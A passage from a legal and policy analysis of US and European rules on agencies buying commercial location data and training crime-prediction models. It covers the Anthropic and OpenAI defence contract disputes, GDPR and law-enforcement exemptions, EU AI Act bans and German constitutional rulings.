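ICE may soon test the ban. In the same month, it awarded the $125 million Thomson Reuters contract, which would help it monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal behaviour before it happens. The example purchase covered the same number of people. ICE told Wilkinson that it would check any use of AI under the contract against the directive. Under the revised directive, the department is also to share its models across agencies, so a model that officials reviewed for one purpose could be used for another.

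| Rule | Whom it binds | Effect on the example purchase | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPM 2024-504-01 | Intelligence agencies | Written assessment and senior approval before buying | In force as amended in February 2025 |
| ICD 505 | Intelligence agencies | Training only on properly obtained data | Not named in the 2026 rescission, but its risk rules rest on a rescinded memorandum |
| Manual 5240.01 | Defence intelligence units | Purchase allowed if the mission needs it | Space Force still applied it in May 2026 |
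| Space Force memorandum | Space Force intelligence | Senior approval of specific queries; no rule on training | Lapses by May 2027 |
| M-25-21 | Civilian agencies | Testing and impact assessment before use | NSPM-11 cited it as current in June 2026 |
| Homeland Security directive | ICE, CBP and the rest of the department | Ban on improper prediction, which one official can waive | Revised version in force since September 2026 |

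### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

A contract can also limit what an agency does, and the agency can't rewrite it alone as it can a directive. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company refused on 26 February, according to a later court opinion's chronology, reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

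Anthropic refused the demand partly because of purchased data. In a statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI could combine the movement and browsing records that agencies buy into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale.

The department answered that law and military policy already covered the restrictions Anthropic wanted, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). But the law on bulk purchases of location data remains unsettled. The department could make the example purchase and still say it doesn't conduct mass surveillance, by defining the term to exclude lawful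 purchases.

On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". This label lets the department exclude a supplier, and the department had mostly applied it to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts because he had relied on two statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in the first case, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against it. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the record behind the government's actions as "slim".

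The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade group CCIA, explains that the majority thought Anthropic's motives irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that under the majority's reading a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable.

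The department can therefore keep excluding Claude, at least under the 2018 law. Anthropic was considering its options after the ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

### OpenAI's clause on purchased data

OpenAI accepted the "all lawful" standard as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. After public criticism, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in early March 2026 that the company and the department would add a clause on surveillance. The clause says that, consistent with applicable law, the department will not intentionally use OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of US persons. This bans deliberately tracking or monitoring them, including by buying or using commercially acquired personal data. Altman added that defence intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use the service without a further change to the contract.

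The clause is more explicit about purchased data than any federal statute. If the department used OpenAI's system to score the million phone owners, that would be hard to describe as anything but deliberate monitoring. Training is easier to defend, since the department could argue that fitting weights to a million rows doesn't track anyone in particular. The clause's reference to applicable law is also ambiguous. It could mean that the ban stands on its own and happens to agree with the law, or that the department promises only what the law already requires. On the second reading, the clause would not forbid anything in the example purchase that the Fourth Amendment and the statutes allow.

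NSPM-11 weakened OpenAI's position, though it did not cancel the clause. It directs national security agencies to make sure, through contract terms or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on or prevent them from using it. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year.

### How far to rely on contract terms

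The best argument for such contract terms is that a company can add them immediately, while Congress and the courts take years. Terms can also be stricter than the law. The defence department's determination to remove Anthropic's terms suggests it expected them to constrain the department, or at least delay it. Staff who want to refuse an improper request can also point to a signed contract.

But the million phone owners aren't parties to any of these contracts and almost certainly couldn't sue over a breach. OpenAI could sue, but a company can usually win only money when the government breaks a contract, not an order to stop. Its main leverage would be to withdraw the service, but NSPM-11 tells agencies to prevent that, and the appeals court's ruling makes it dangerous.

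The company would also have to discover the breach. Anthropic argued in court that it can't control its models once the government runs them in classified settings (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). The public knows even less than the company, since OpenAI published only extracts of its contract when it announced the agreement. Outsiders therefore can't check whether another clause qualifies the one on surveillance.

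Defenders of the department object on different grounds, arguing that private companies shouldn't decide how the military uses its tools. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, criticises Judge Lin for underestimating the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The point has some weight even for people who dislike surveillance, because a company can add or drop a restriction without a vote in Congress, and an agency that dislikes one supplier's terms can go to another.

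What an "any lawful use" term permits changes with the law. If the Supreme Court held that buying location data is a search, the department would lose both its legal and its contractual permission. Until then, the department's own lawyers decide in practice what is lawful.

Neither company's terms would stop the example purchase if the agency didn't use their models for it. The agency could fit 51 numbers to a table of a million rows with free software on an ordinary computer. The contract that would matter is the broker's licence for the location file, in which the broker could ban training models or identifying phone owners. But the broker would lose a customer by doing so, and the phone owners couldn't enforce that ban either.

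## Public-sector exemptions in European data protection law

A US agency can generally buy data unless a rule forbids it. In the European Union, by contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires anyone who collects, stores, analyses or sells personal data to have a legal ground for doing so. Buying data counts as collecting it, and the regulation makes no exception for data that is for sale. An agency buying from a broker therefore has to find permission in a statute.

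Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, and the definition mentions location data and online identifiers. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, accepted that coded data can be personal for one holder but not for another. The agency in the example purchase couldn't use this ruling to argue that its data isn't personal, because it plans to match phones to people whom police have charged.

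### What "exemption" can mean

Governments often cite a public-sector exemption when asked about these rules. "Exemption" can refer to any of three rules with very different effects.

The GDPR does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law, and the EU treaty leaves national security to each member state alone. EU data protection law therefore does not bind an agency in its national security work.

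The GDPR also does not apply to police and other authorities when they process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The Law Enforcement Directive (Directive 2016/680) covers that processing instead. A directive sets results that each country must achieve through its own statutes, so the details vary.

Article 23 of the GDPR lets a legislature narrow certain rights and duties for aims such as security, prosecution and taxation, if the law is necessary and proportionate. The GDPR still applies. Such a law can limit people's right to know about the processing, but it can't remove the need for a legal ground or lift the ban on using sensitive data.

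Exemption from the GDPR depends more on the kind of activity than on the kind of body carrying it out. In *Latvijas Republikas Saeima* (2021), a case about Latvia's disclosure of drivers' penalty points, the Court of Justice read the national-security exclusion narrowly, holding that processing is not exempt just because only a state would do it.

Suppose three agencies in an EU country each make the example purchase. A tax office wants to predict tax evasion, a police force wants to predict burglary, and an intelligence service wants to predict terrorism.

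| Buyer | Law governing the buyer | Law governing the broker's sale | What the buyer must tell phone owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax office | GDPR | GDPR | Who holds their data and why, usually within a month |
| Police force | National statutes under the Law Enforcement Directive | GDPR | General public information, with personal notice in specific cases |
| Intelligence service | National law and the European human rights treaties | GDPR | Whatever national law requires |

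### The tax office

Companies that process personal data without consent often rely on their "legitimate interests", but the GDPR denies that ground to public authorities performing their tasks. A tax office that bought three months of location data on a million people to train a model would have to rely on Article 6(1)(e), which covers processing necessary for a task in the public interest or for the exercise of official authority. Under Article 6(3), national or EU law must provide the basis for that processing. A statute that requires the office to collect taxes gives it a task, but the office must still show that it needs the data to perform that task.

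The closest ruling is *'SS' SIA* (Case C-175/20), from February 2022. SS ran a Latvian classified advertising website where car sellers gave their name and phone number and the car's make, model, chassis number and price (Barbey, 2022, *L'application du RGPD aux autorités fiscales*). After SS cut off the tax authority's access to the advertisements, the authority demanded in August 2018 that the company either restore it or provide details of every car advertisement from the previous seven weeks, followed by monthly updates with no end date.

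The Court held that the GDPR applied because the authority was collecting information for tax purposes and not for a criminal case, even if some of the data might later help a prosecutor. According to Horten's *Tax authorities must comply with GDPR in connection with controls*, the authority could not collect data in a general and undifferentiated way and had to keep to what was strictly necessary, even though tax legislation let it ask for information. The Court did not ban bulk requests, however. *CJEU Rules on Scope of GDPR for Tax Authority Requests*, from the legal journal eucrim, reports that an authority may make them if it needs the data for specific purposes and the period covered is no longer than strictly necessary. The title of Schröder's analysis of the case says that the GDPR "does not prevent effective administration (but requires appropriate legal bases)".

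The Latvian authority had required the company to hand over the data, as Mikiver and Siitam (2024) note in *Data-driven Public Administration and the GDPR*, whereas a broker sells data willingly. That difference does little to reduce the tax office's duties, because the duties in the ruling apply to the authority's own collection and use of data.

The example purchase would be much harder to justify than the car advertisements, each of which concerned a possible taxable sale. The woman's breakfast at 7.42 has no bearing on her tax. The office could reply that the model also needs records of honest people, but the legal test is what the office needs to collect tax, and the office would have to explain why a sample, or a narrower set of places and dates, wouldn't be enough.

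**Purpose limitation.** Article 5 requires anyone who collects data to do so for specified purposes and not to reuse it in a way incompatible with them. Article 6(4) lists what to consider when deciding whether a new use is compatible:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which the person gave the data
- whether the data is sensitive
- the consequences for the person
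- safeguards such as encryption or coded identities

This compatibility test applies to the broker when it passes on app data, and to the tax office if it later reuses the file for another purpose. Here, weather forecasting has no link to tax enforcement, the file shows where people sleep and worship, and people may be investigated as a result. Pseudonymisation doesn't help much if the office plans to re-identify people. An incompatible reuse can still be lawful if the person consents to it or a proportionate statute provides for it.

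The GDPR also treats reuse for statistics as compatible with the original purpose if there are safeguards. The office might argue that its training qualifies because it produces only 51 numbers, which resemble statistics. But under the regulation's preamble, statistical results must not support decisions about particular people. That would allow a model that estimates how much tax a region loses, but not one built to score individuals.

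Article 9 of the GDPR generally forbids processing data that reveals, among other things, someone's religion, politics, health or sex life. The ban also covers data that reveals these facts indirectly. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the Court of Justice held that a spouse's name on a public declaration was sensitive because readers could infer sexual orientation from it. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), it held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban applies to the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. A 90-day location file bought by a tax office would contain visits to clinics and mosques and show which phones spend the night side by side. The broker could delete the clinic and mosque visits before delivery, but deleting the overnight records would also remove the home locations that the office needs to identify people. To use the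 file, the office would need a statute based on a substantial public interest, with specific safeguards.

Article 14 of the GDPR requires an organisation that gets personal data from someone else to tell the people concerned, within a month, who it is, what it is doing with the data and where the data came from. A government office that buys data on a million people without their names could claim that contacting them would take disproportionate effort, but it would then have to protect them in other ways, such as by publishing the information. The office is also exempt if a statute expressly provides for obtaining the data and protects people's interests.

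Regulators can order a public authority to delete personal data if it didn't properly inform the people concerned. During the pandemic, the Budapest district of Újpest obtained residents' records from other public bodies to find people who qualified for aid, but didn't inform the residents in time. In that case, the Court of Justice held in 2024 that a data protection authority can order the deletion of unlawfully processed data even if nobody has requested it, and even if the data came from a third party. Such orders matter more in countries such as Germany, where regulators generally can't fine public authorities.

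Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a woman had been refused a loan after a German credit agency gave her a poor score. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. So a tax office couldn't avoid Article 22 by having an official sign off every audit that a model recommended. A statute can authorise automated decisions if it includes safeguards, and the preamble mentions tax evasion as a reason for doing so.

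### The police force

The data protection law that applies to a tax office can depend on the task it is performing. When German tax authorities investigate tax crimes, they have prosecutors' powers, and the Law Enforcement Directive applies to them as it does to the police.

Under Article 8 of the directive, police may process data only if a law allows it and they need the data for a police task. The law must specify the objectives, the data and the purposes. *Rechtliche Voraussetzungen und Grenzen des behördlichen Ankaufs von personenbezogenen Daten aus Werbedatenbanken* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2025), a report by the German parliament's research service, concludes that neither the federal police nor the Federal Criminal Police Office has a suitable legal power to buy data from brokers. Both may sometimes collect data from private companies without telling the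 person concerned. But these general powers don't cover methods as intrusive as long-term observation or undercover agents, and according to the report, brokers' profiles give a comparably deep view of someone's life.

Prosecutors have more freedom to buy data. German courts have let them buy evidence even when the seller obtained it illegally, as with stolen bank data in tax cases. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court also allowed prosecutors to ask card companies which customers had paid a certain sum to a certain recipient within a set period. The court considered the intrusion minor because the request covered only a narrow group whose own conduct had raised suspicion. The researchers doubt that this reasoning extends to brokers' databases, though they say it depends on the individual case. The example purchase would be hard to defend because nearly all of the million owners have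 done nothing to raise suspicion.

State police forces have their own statutes, which the research service did not examine. *Deutsche Polizei nutzt offenbar rechtswidrig Databroker* (Meineck, 2026) reports that police in Brandenburg and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern have obtained data from brokers, and that the data obtained by Mecklenburg-Vorpommern's police included location data. None of Germany's 16 state data protection authorities could point to a specific legal basis, and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern's authority opened an investigation. That state's police say they will stop using commercial data.

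The directive's rule on sensitive data is stricter than its general rule. Under Article 10, police may process such data only where "strictly necessary", with safeguards, and only if a law authorises it, someone's life or physical safety requires it, or the person has plainly made the data public. In a 2023 ruling on Bulgaria, the Court rejected the systematic collection of fingerprints, photographs and DNA from everyone formally accused of an intentional offence, because police had to show a strict need in each case. If police can't routinely take fingerprints from people facing charges, they would struggle to justify buying data on the religious and medical visits of people they don't suspect. Carrying a phone to a clinic also doesn't count as making the visit public.

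Article 11 covers profiling, meaning automated processing that evaluates someone, including by predicting their behaviour or movements. Police can't base a seriously harmful decision solely on a profile unless a law permits it and gives the person at least the right to have a human intervene. The article also prohibits profiling "that results in discrimination" on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnicity or religion. Because this ban depends on results, a person wouldn't have to prove that officials intended to discriminate, whereas a plaintiff suing under the US equal protection clause would.

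It is less clear whether police need a judge's approval to buy the file. In *Prokuratuur* (2021), an Estonian case, the Court required a court or independent body to review police requests for phone companies' traffic or location data in advance, however short the period covered. That ruling interpreted a directive on electronic communications providers, which data brokers are not. In *Landeck* (2024), where Austrian police had tried to unlock a suspect's phone themselves, the Court found a similar requirement in the Law Enforcement Directive and the EU's charter of fundamental rights, because the phone's contents could reveal very precise details of private life. The file's ninety days of movements also reveal a lot, so *Landeck* gives critics a good argument that police need prior review whether they demand the file or buy it. The Court has not ruled on a purchase.

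### The intelligence service

In *Privacy International* (2020), the Court considered a British law that let ministers order phone and internet companies to pass customers' traffic and location data to the intelligence agencies in bulk. The Court rejected several governments' argument that this was a national security matter outside EU law. The judges found that the law concerned the companies' conduct as much as the agencies', and EU law regulates the companies (UK Human Rights Blog, 2020).

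The Court held that governments can't require companies to hand over or keep traffic and location data indiscriminately, even for national security. In *La Quadrature du Net*, decided the same day, it made an exception for serious threats to national security, limited in scope and duration to what is strictly necessary, according to Digital Watch's *CJEU rules bulk data collection by EU national agencies illegal*.

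These rulings depend on the state having ordered a company to act. The Court added that if a state acts directly, without imposing duties on providers, only national law protects the data, except where EU rules on police data apply. An intelligence service that buys the 9 billion points imposes no duty on anyone, so it can avoid EU limits that would apply if the government ordered a phone company to supply similar records. This is the nearest European equivalent to the data broker loophole, but it covers only purchases for national security. A service that used the file to predict burglaries would have trouble claiming the exclusion after *Latvijas Republikas Saeima*. The type of work also matters where one ministry oversees both the police and the domestic intelligence service, as Austria's interior ministry does. Meineck (2026) reports in *Regierung in Österreich will Menschen mit illegalen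 Daten orten können* that this ministry has acquired Webloc.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and has no exclusion for national security. Any interference must have a basis in accessible and foreseeable law and be necessary in a democratic society. In *Uzun v. Germany* (2010), police had tracked a bombing suspect by GPS for about three months, the same length of time the example purchase covers. The European Court of Human Rights found an interference but accepted it because the crimes were very serious and other methods had failed. Neither reason would apply to an agency that buys data on a million people it doesn't suspect.

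In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights treated bulk interception as a process with several stages and found that the intrusion grows as an intelligence service moves from storing messages to examining them. The court required independent approval at the start and supervision throughout, and found that the British system fell short. It also held that when a service receives intercepted material from a foreign agency, the law must prevent it from using that route to get around its own legal limits. Although a broker isn't a foreign agency, buying data from one creates the same danger, so this part of the judgment is probably the best Strasbourg authority against unregulated purchases.

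Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 treaty on data protection, requires states to obtain data fairly and to keep it for specified purposes. It allows exceptions for state security if a law provides for them and they are necessary. Individuals can't bring a case under it, but the Strasbourg court refers to it when interpreting Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

**National statutes.** In Britain, the intelligence agencies need a warrant approved by a judicial commissioner to keep a "bulk personal dataset", meaning data mostly about people of no interest to them, however they obtained it. The example purchase fits this definition. The agencies had held such datasets secretly for years before warrants were required. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, the tribunal that hears complaints about the agencies found in 2017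 that the system had complied with Article 8 from the time the government acknowledged it.

German law is less settled. The government regards brokers' data as coming from generally accessible sources, and confirmed this in December 2025 in a parliamentary answer, *Nutzung von kommerziell erhältlichen personenbezogenen Daten und daraus gewonnenen Informationen* (Bundesregierung, 2025). If that is right, buying the data intrudes on people no more than reading a public website. The parliamentary researchers disagree, because much of the data comes from apps and loyalty schemes that outsiders can't see, and brokers combine it into profiles. They add that it makes no difference to the person concerned whether a company hands over her data under an order or a sales contract. *Nachrichtendienstliche Datenkäufe* (Ruckerbauer and Wetzling, 2024) reports that some brokers offer information exclusively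 to intelligence services. Such information is hard to describe as generally accessible.

German courts haven't decided the point. If a purchase does interfere with basic rights, the service needs a statute that allows it, and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste considered three candidates:

- A clause written with purchased advertising data in mind lets the foreign intelligence service pass data on to other bodies but not acquire it.
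- The power to intercept communications doesn't include buying records of them, because a broker may have gathered data that the service could not lawfully have collected itself.
- The general power to use covert methods might cover purchases. But the list of methods is in an internal rulebook that the public can't read, and the statute has no specific protection for the most intimate part of private life.

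The researchers leave open whether the third is good enough. They found no rule against the services using data that a third party collected illegally, though the illegality makes the interference more serious and could make a particular purchase disproportionate. In August 2026 members of parliament asked the government which legal basis the services rely on. They assumed in their question, which the Bundestag published, that no specific one exists.

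### The broker's side of the sale

None of these exclusions covers the broker, since it isn't a public authority and doesn't carry out national security activities. The Court confirmed in *La Quadrature du Net* that the GDPR applies to private parties even when they process data for purposes such as security. The GDPR also applies to brokers outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people in it. An intelligence service can therefore buy data lawfully even when the broker breaks the law by selling it.

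Eubelius' *Information requested by the tax authorities* (2022), a law firm's note on the Latvian case, warns that companies risk breaching the GDPR if they give data to the tax authorities without checking the request. A broker is in a weaker position than a company that receives a binding demand because it can't claim a legal obligation to disclose, though it could try two other grounds.

A data broker may try to justify a sale by its own legitimate interests. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that sold members' details to sponsors, the EU Court of Justice accepted that a purely commercial interest can count. But selling the data without asking people first must be necessary, and the seller must consider what they would reasonably expect. Few people expect a weather app to supply data to an intelligence service. The broker also can't rely on an interest in fighting crime,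 because the Court held in *Meta Platforms* that this is unrelated to a private company's commercial activity.

The other ground is consent, which must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. In *Planet49* (2019), the Court ruled that a box ticked in advance isn't consent and that users must be told whether third parties will get access. The woman with the weather app agreed to receive a forecast and perhaps to share data with "advertising partners", but she didn't agree to a sale to the state. For her consent to support the example purchase, the app would have to ask her separately whether it may sell her movements to an agency that predicts crime. She would have to be able to refuse without losing her forecast, and to withdraw her consent later. If the data reveals her religion or health, her consent must also be explicit.

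A broker that relies on an app to get proper consent must still be able to prove that consent, and each additional company between them makes this harder. Meineck (2025), in *Bundesregierung macht Datenkauf zum Staatsgeheimnis*, reports that data protection specialists think the trade generally violates the GDPR. The German government leaves data protection authorities to judge whether brokers collect data legally. This is the correct division of labour, but it allows an agency to buy data without checking whether they did.

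### Action against sellers in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have done little to stop the trade. In September 2025 the Irish broadcaster RTÉ found that the movements of tens of thousands of Irish phones were for sale, and it could trace some of the phones from prisons, military bases and clinics to home addresses. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) said it was "extremely concerned". By 6 October the broker had agreed to suspend services using Irish location data for at least 28 days (DPC, 2025). The DPC also identified two companies in other EU countries, but it had to work through the authorities there, which oversee the firms based in their territory.

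According to the same announcement, an advertising auction system that is the subject of a long-running inquiry doesn't reveal precise locations to third parties. The inquiry may therefore not affect brokers who get exact coordinates in other ways.

The largest penalty was against Google, which isn't a broker. On 21 September 2026 the DPC fined it €403 million over three location features, including Location History, for breaches between May 2018 and February 2020, according to Duball's *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*. Police used Location History in the same period to find Okello Chatrie. Euractiv's *Confidentialité des données de localisation* reports that Google had not obtained valid consent, partly because people might not have known what it was doing. If Google lacked valid consent to use its own customers' data, a broker's case for selling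 data from someone else's app looks very weak. But the inquiry took more than six years, and most brokers are much smaller and harder to find.

The Dutch regulator fined Experian Nederland €2.7 million, which TechGDPR's *Transparency and information obligation under GDPR* uses to illustrate the duty to inform people. The fine did not concern a sale to a government, though Experian also sold Durham police the household categories used in the force's model. The EU's data protection authorities chose the duty to inform as the subject of their joint enforcement in 2026. The duty is relevant to the data trade because most people whose data is sold don't know the trade exists.

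A phone owner in the EU can ask a broker what data it holds on her and who received it, which would be difficult in the United States. The Court ruled in 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that the answer must generally name the actual recipients. She would first have to work out which broker to ask, and give it her phone's advertising identifier so that it could find her records. If a police force or an intelligence service received the data, a national law under Article 23 might allow the broker to withhold that recipient's name.

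## European and British rules on training and predicting

If an agency in the EU bought the location file without a legal ground, trained its crime model and then deleted all 9 billion points, it would still have the model's 51 numbers. Data protection law covers only personal data, so it would apply to those numbers only if a trained model contains personal data.

### When a model contains personal data

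In September 2024, Ireland's data protection regulator put this question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. The EDPB answered that December in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which guides regulators but doesn't bind courts.

The Board found that a trained model is not always anonymous, because training data can remain "absorbed" in the weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set, or obtain it by querying the model, deliberately or by accident. Regulators decide case by case and must consider every means of getting the data that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

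The crime model should pass, because its 51 numbers can't contain anyone's movements. A neural network that had memorised people's movements might fail.

The Board then considered what happens if the developer had no right to use the training data:

- If the model still contains personal data and the developer keeps using it, the regulator must judge whether the original fault also makes the later use unlawful.
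- If another organisation uses such a model, it should first have checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found an infringement.
- If the model is anonymous and running it involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it. If the user feeds in new personal data, the GDPR covers that data, but the earlier fault doesn't make the new processing unlawful.

This reasoning favours agencies that train simple models. A tax office that bought the file unlawfully could keep its model's 51 numbers, but it would need a legal ground to use the 90 days of new movement data that each new score requires. An office whose model still contained personal data would be in a weaker position.

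Regulators can still act against the original training. The measures the EDPB lists include fines and, in suitable cases, orders to erase the dataset or the model itself. Unlike the FTC, these regulators can also give such orders to public authorities.

The opinion leaves some of the hardest questions about the example purchase unanswered. It counts data from brokers as "third-party data", but it doesn't analyse the GDPR's rules on sensitive data, automated decisions or incompatible reuse. Much of it concerns companies' legitimate interests, a ground that a tax office can't use for its official tasks. The opinion interprets only the GDPR, but its anonymity test should carry over to the police because the Law Enforcement Directive defines personal data in the same way. The police must erase data they processed without a legal power.

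In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI on its users' public posts and refused to block the training. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics. Although this was a copyright case, the ruling supports the Board's view that weights can hold training material. The same month, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that developing AI can be a legitimate interest. The change would help brokers and vendors more than agencies.

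### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

The EU's AI Act deals with the finished system. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has prohibited anyone from selling, putting into service or using an AI system that predicts whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits. The Act's preamble bases the ban on the presumption of innocence and gives examples of facts that can't justify a prediction on their own, such as a person's nationality, address, debts or type of car.

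All fifty features in the crime model describe movements, so its scores depend on profiling alone. A police force in the EU couldn't lawfully use it on any of the million owners, however accurate it was, while no American law has a ban this broad.

The ban has several limits:

Police may use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, if a witness and a receipt connect a man to a burned warehouse, AI may help detectives assess his involvement.

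The ban covers predictions about people, not places, so an agency could use the same file to predict which streets will have the most burglaries next month and send patrols there.

An agency might add an old police caution to the fifty features and argue that the score is no longer based "solely" on profiling. In the *SCHUFA* case on credit scores, the Court of Justice looked at what actually determined the outcome, which suggests that a token addition wouldn't work. Durham's HART model is a harder case because most of its predictors came from people's criminal records. Those are verifiable facts, but they concern earlier crimes, not the one the model predicts.

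The ban does not cover training, because Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes into service, apart from tests in real-world conditions. An agency could buy the file, train the model and store it without breaching the Act, though data protection law would still apply to the purchase and the training.

### Training data for high-risk systems

Police tools that predict offending without relying solely on profiling are "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. Article 10 sets rules for their training data. The developer must document where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. It must also examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose.

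It would be difficult for the crime model's training data to meet these standards, because its location points are inaccurate, it probably overrepresents Android phones, and its labels are based on criminal charges. The developer would also have to record that people had shared their location to get a weather forecast. Article 10 doesn't prohibit training on such data, but the record would give a data protection regulator good evidence that the data had been reused for an incompatible purpose.

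These duties don't apply yet. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of its "digital omnibus", a package that amends several digital laws. The AI part became Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026 and effective three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to write technical standards for developers, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The later dates in the table come from *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

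| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, including the ban on predicting crime solely from profiling |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans, which leave the crime-prediction ban unchanged |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for standalone high-risk systems, including police risk assessments |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

Until December 2027, a police force can use a prediction tool that falls outside the ban even if the tool doesn't meet the Act's standards for training data. The omnibus also makes it easier to process sensitive data to find and correct bias, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A developer could rely on this change to keep records of mosque visits and check whether its model flags Muslims too often, but not to use those visits as an input to the model.

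### Sandboxes and national security

Article 59 of the EU AI Act lets developers reuse personal data for training in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which they test AI before release. The data must have been lawfully collected for another purpose, and the system must serve a substantial public interest in an area such as public safety or health. Developers must show that anonymous or synthetic data wouldn't be enough. They must work in an isolated environment, delete the data afterwards and not let the processing lead to decisions about the people the data describes.

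Police also need a specific EU or national law before they can use this route. For the example purchase, the agency would have to argue that the data were "lawfully collected" even though the broker's consent from phone owners is so weak. The sandbox is also meant to help developers build systems that comply with the Act, but the crime model could never lawfully go into service.

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service could therefore train the model and score people for terrorism without being subject to the crime-prediction ban. If it passed the system to the police to predict burglaries, the Act would apply, because the use would no longer be exclusively for national security. The exemption covers any type of organisation, including a private contractor working only on national security.

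### Germany's ruling on police data analysis

German constitutional law limits automated analysis even of data that police already hold. Hesse and Hamburg had each passed a law that let police link their databases and analyse them with software to prevent serious crime. Police in Hesse used their platform, hessenDATA, thousands of times a year, while Hamburg's police had not yet used the power. On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court found both provisions unconstitutional, in a decision summarised in its *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023). Hamburg's provision became void at once, but Hesse could keep using its own, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023 at the latest.

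The German court held that automated analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data the software processes, including people it never flags. Orin Kerr's approach to the Fourth Amendment leads to nearly the opposite result, because it depends on what the software shows to a person. The German court also treated the analysis as a separate interference from the original collection, because linking lawfully held records can produce new knowledge about someone. It judged the two laws by what they allowed, even though the technology for unlimited analysis did not yet exist.

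The more serious the interference, the stronger the reason police need. The most serious kind requires an "identifiable danger" to something as important as life or liberty. Police must have specific facts, not just general experience of crime, that point to a type of incident, a foreseeable period and particular people.

The Federal Constitutional Court (2023) considers an interference more serious when it involves precise movement profiles or machine assessments of how dangerous an individual is. The judges called such assessments "predictive policing". Analysis that only identifies dangerous places is generally less serious. Police may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards, because the results can be difficult to check and the software may discriminate.

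The example purchase combines most of the features that worried the judges. It covers 90 days of movements for a million people, each person receives a score, and the agency has no specific danger in mind. The agency also bought its data, whereas the data in the Hesse case at least came from police files.

It is less clear whether the ruling restricts training alone. The court said that police may not search large amounts of personal data for unknown patterns unless they have specific grounds or the law limits their methods. Training a crime model is a search of that kind, so the passage is probably the best authority in German law for requiring a statute before police train such models. A defender of the training could say that the judges were concerned with new knowledge about people, and that adjusting weights gives police none until they run the model on someone.

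### German laws that allow police to train AI

German legislatures have started to pass such statutes. Hamburg's police data law has allowed training on personal data since early 2025. In September 2025, a bill in Baden-Württemberg's state parliament proposed a legal basis for using personal data to develop, train, test, validate and monitor IT products (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2025). The parliament adopted it that November. In the *Gesetz zur Einführung einer automatisierten Datenanalyse und zur Änderung weiterer polizeirechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025), the state government said it wanted police to be able to develop their own software and depend less on products from outside Europe.

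Berlin's governing coalition proposed a reform of the city's police law in summer 2025, according to the Humanistische Union's *Problematische Entwicklungen im Polizeirecht*. The city's parliament passed the reform in December. Section 42d covers training and testing AI. A federal bill introduced in the Bundestag in 2026 would create a similar power, which expressly includes self-learning systems.

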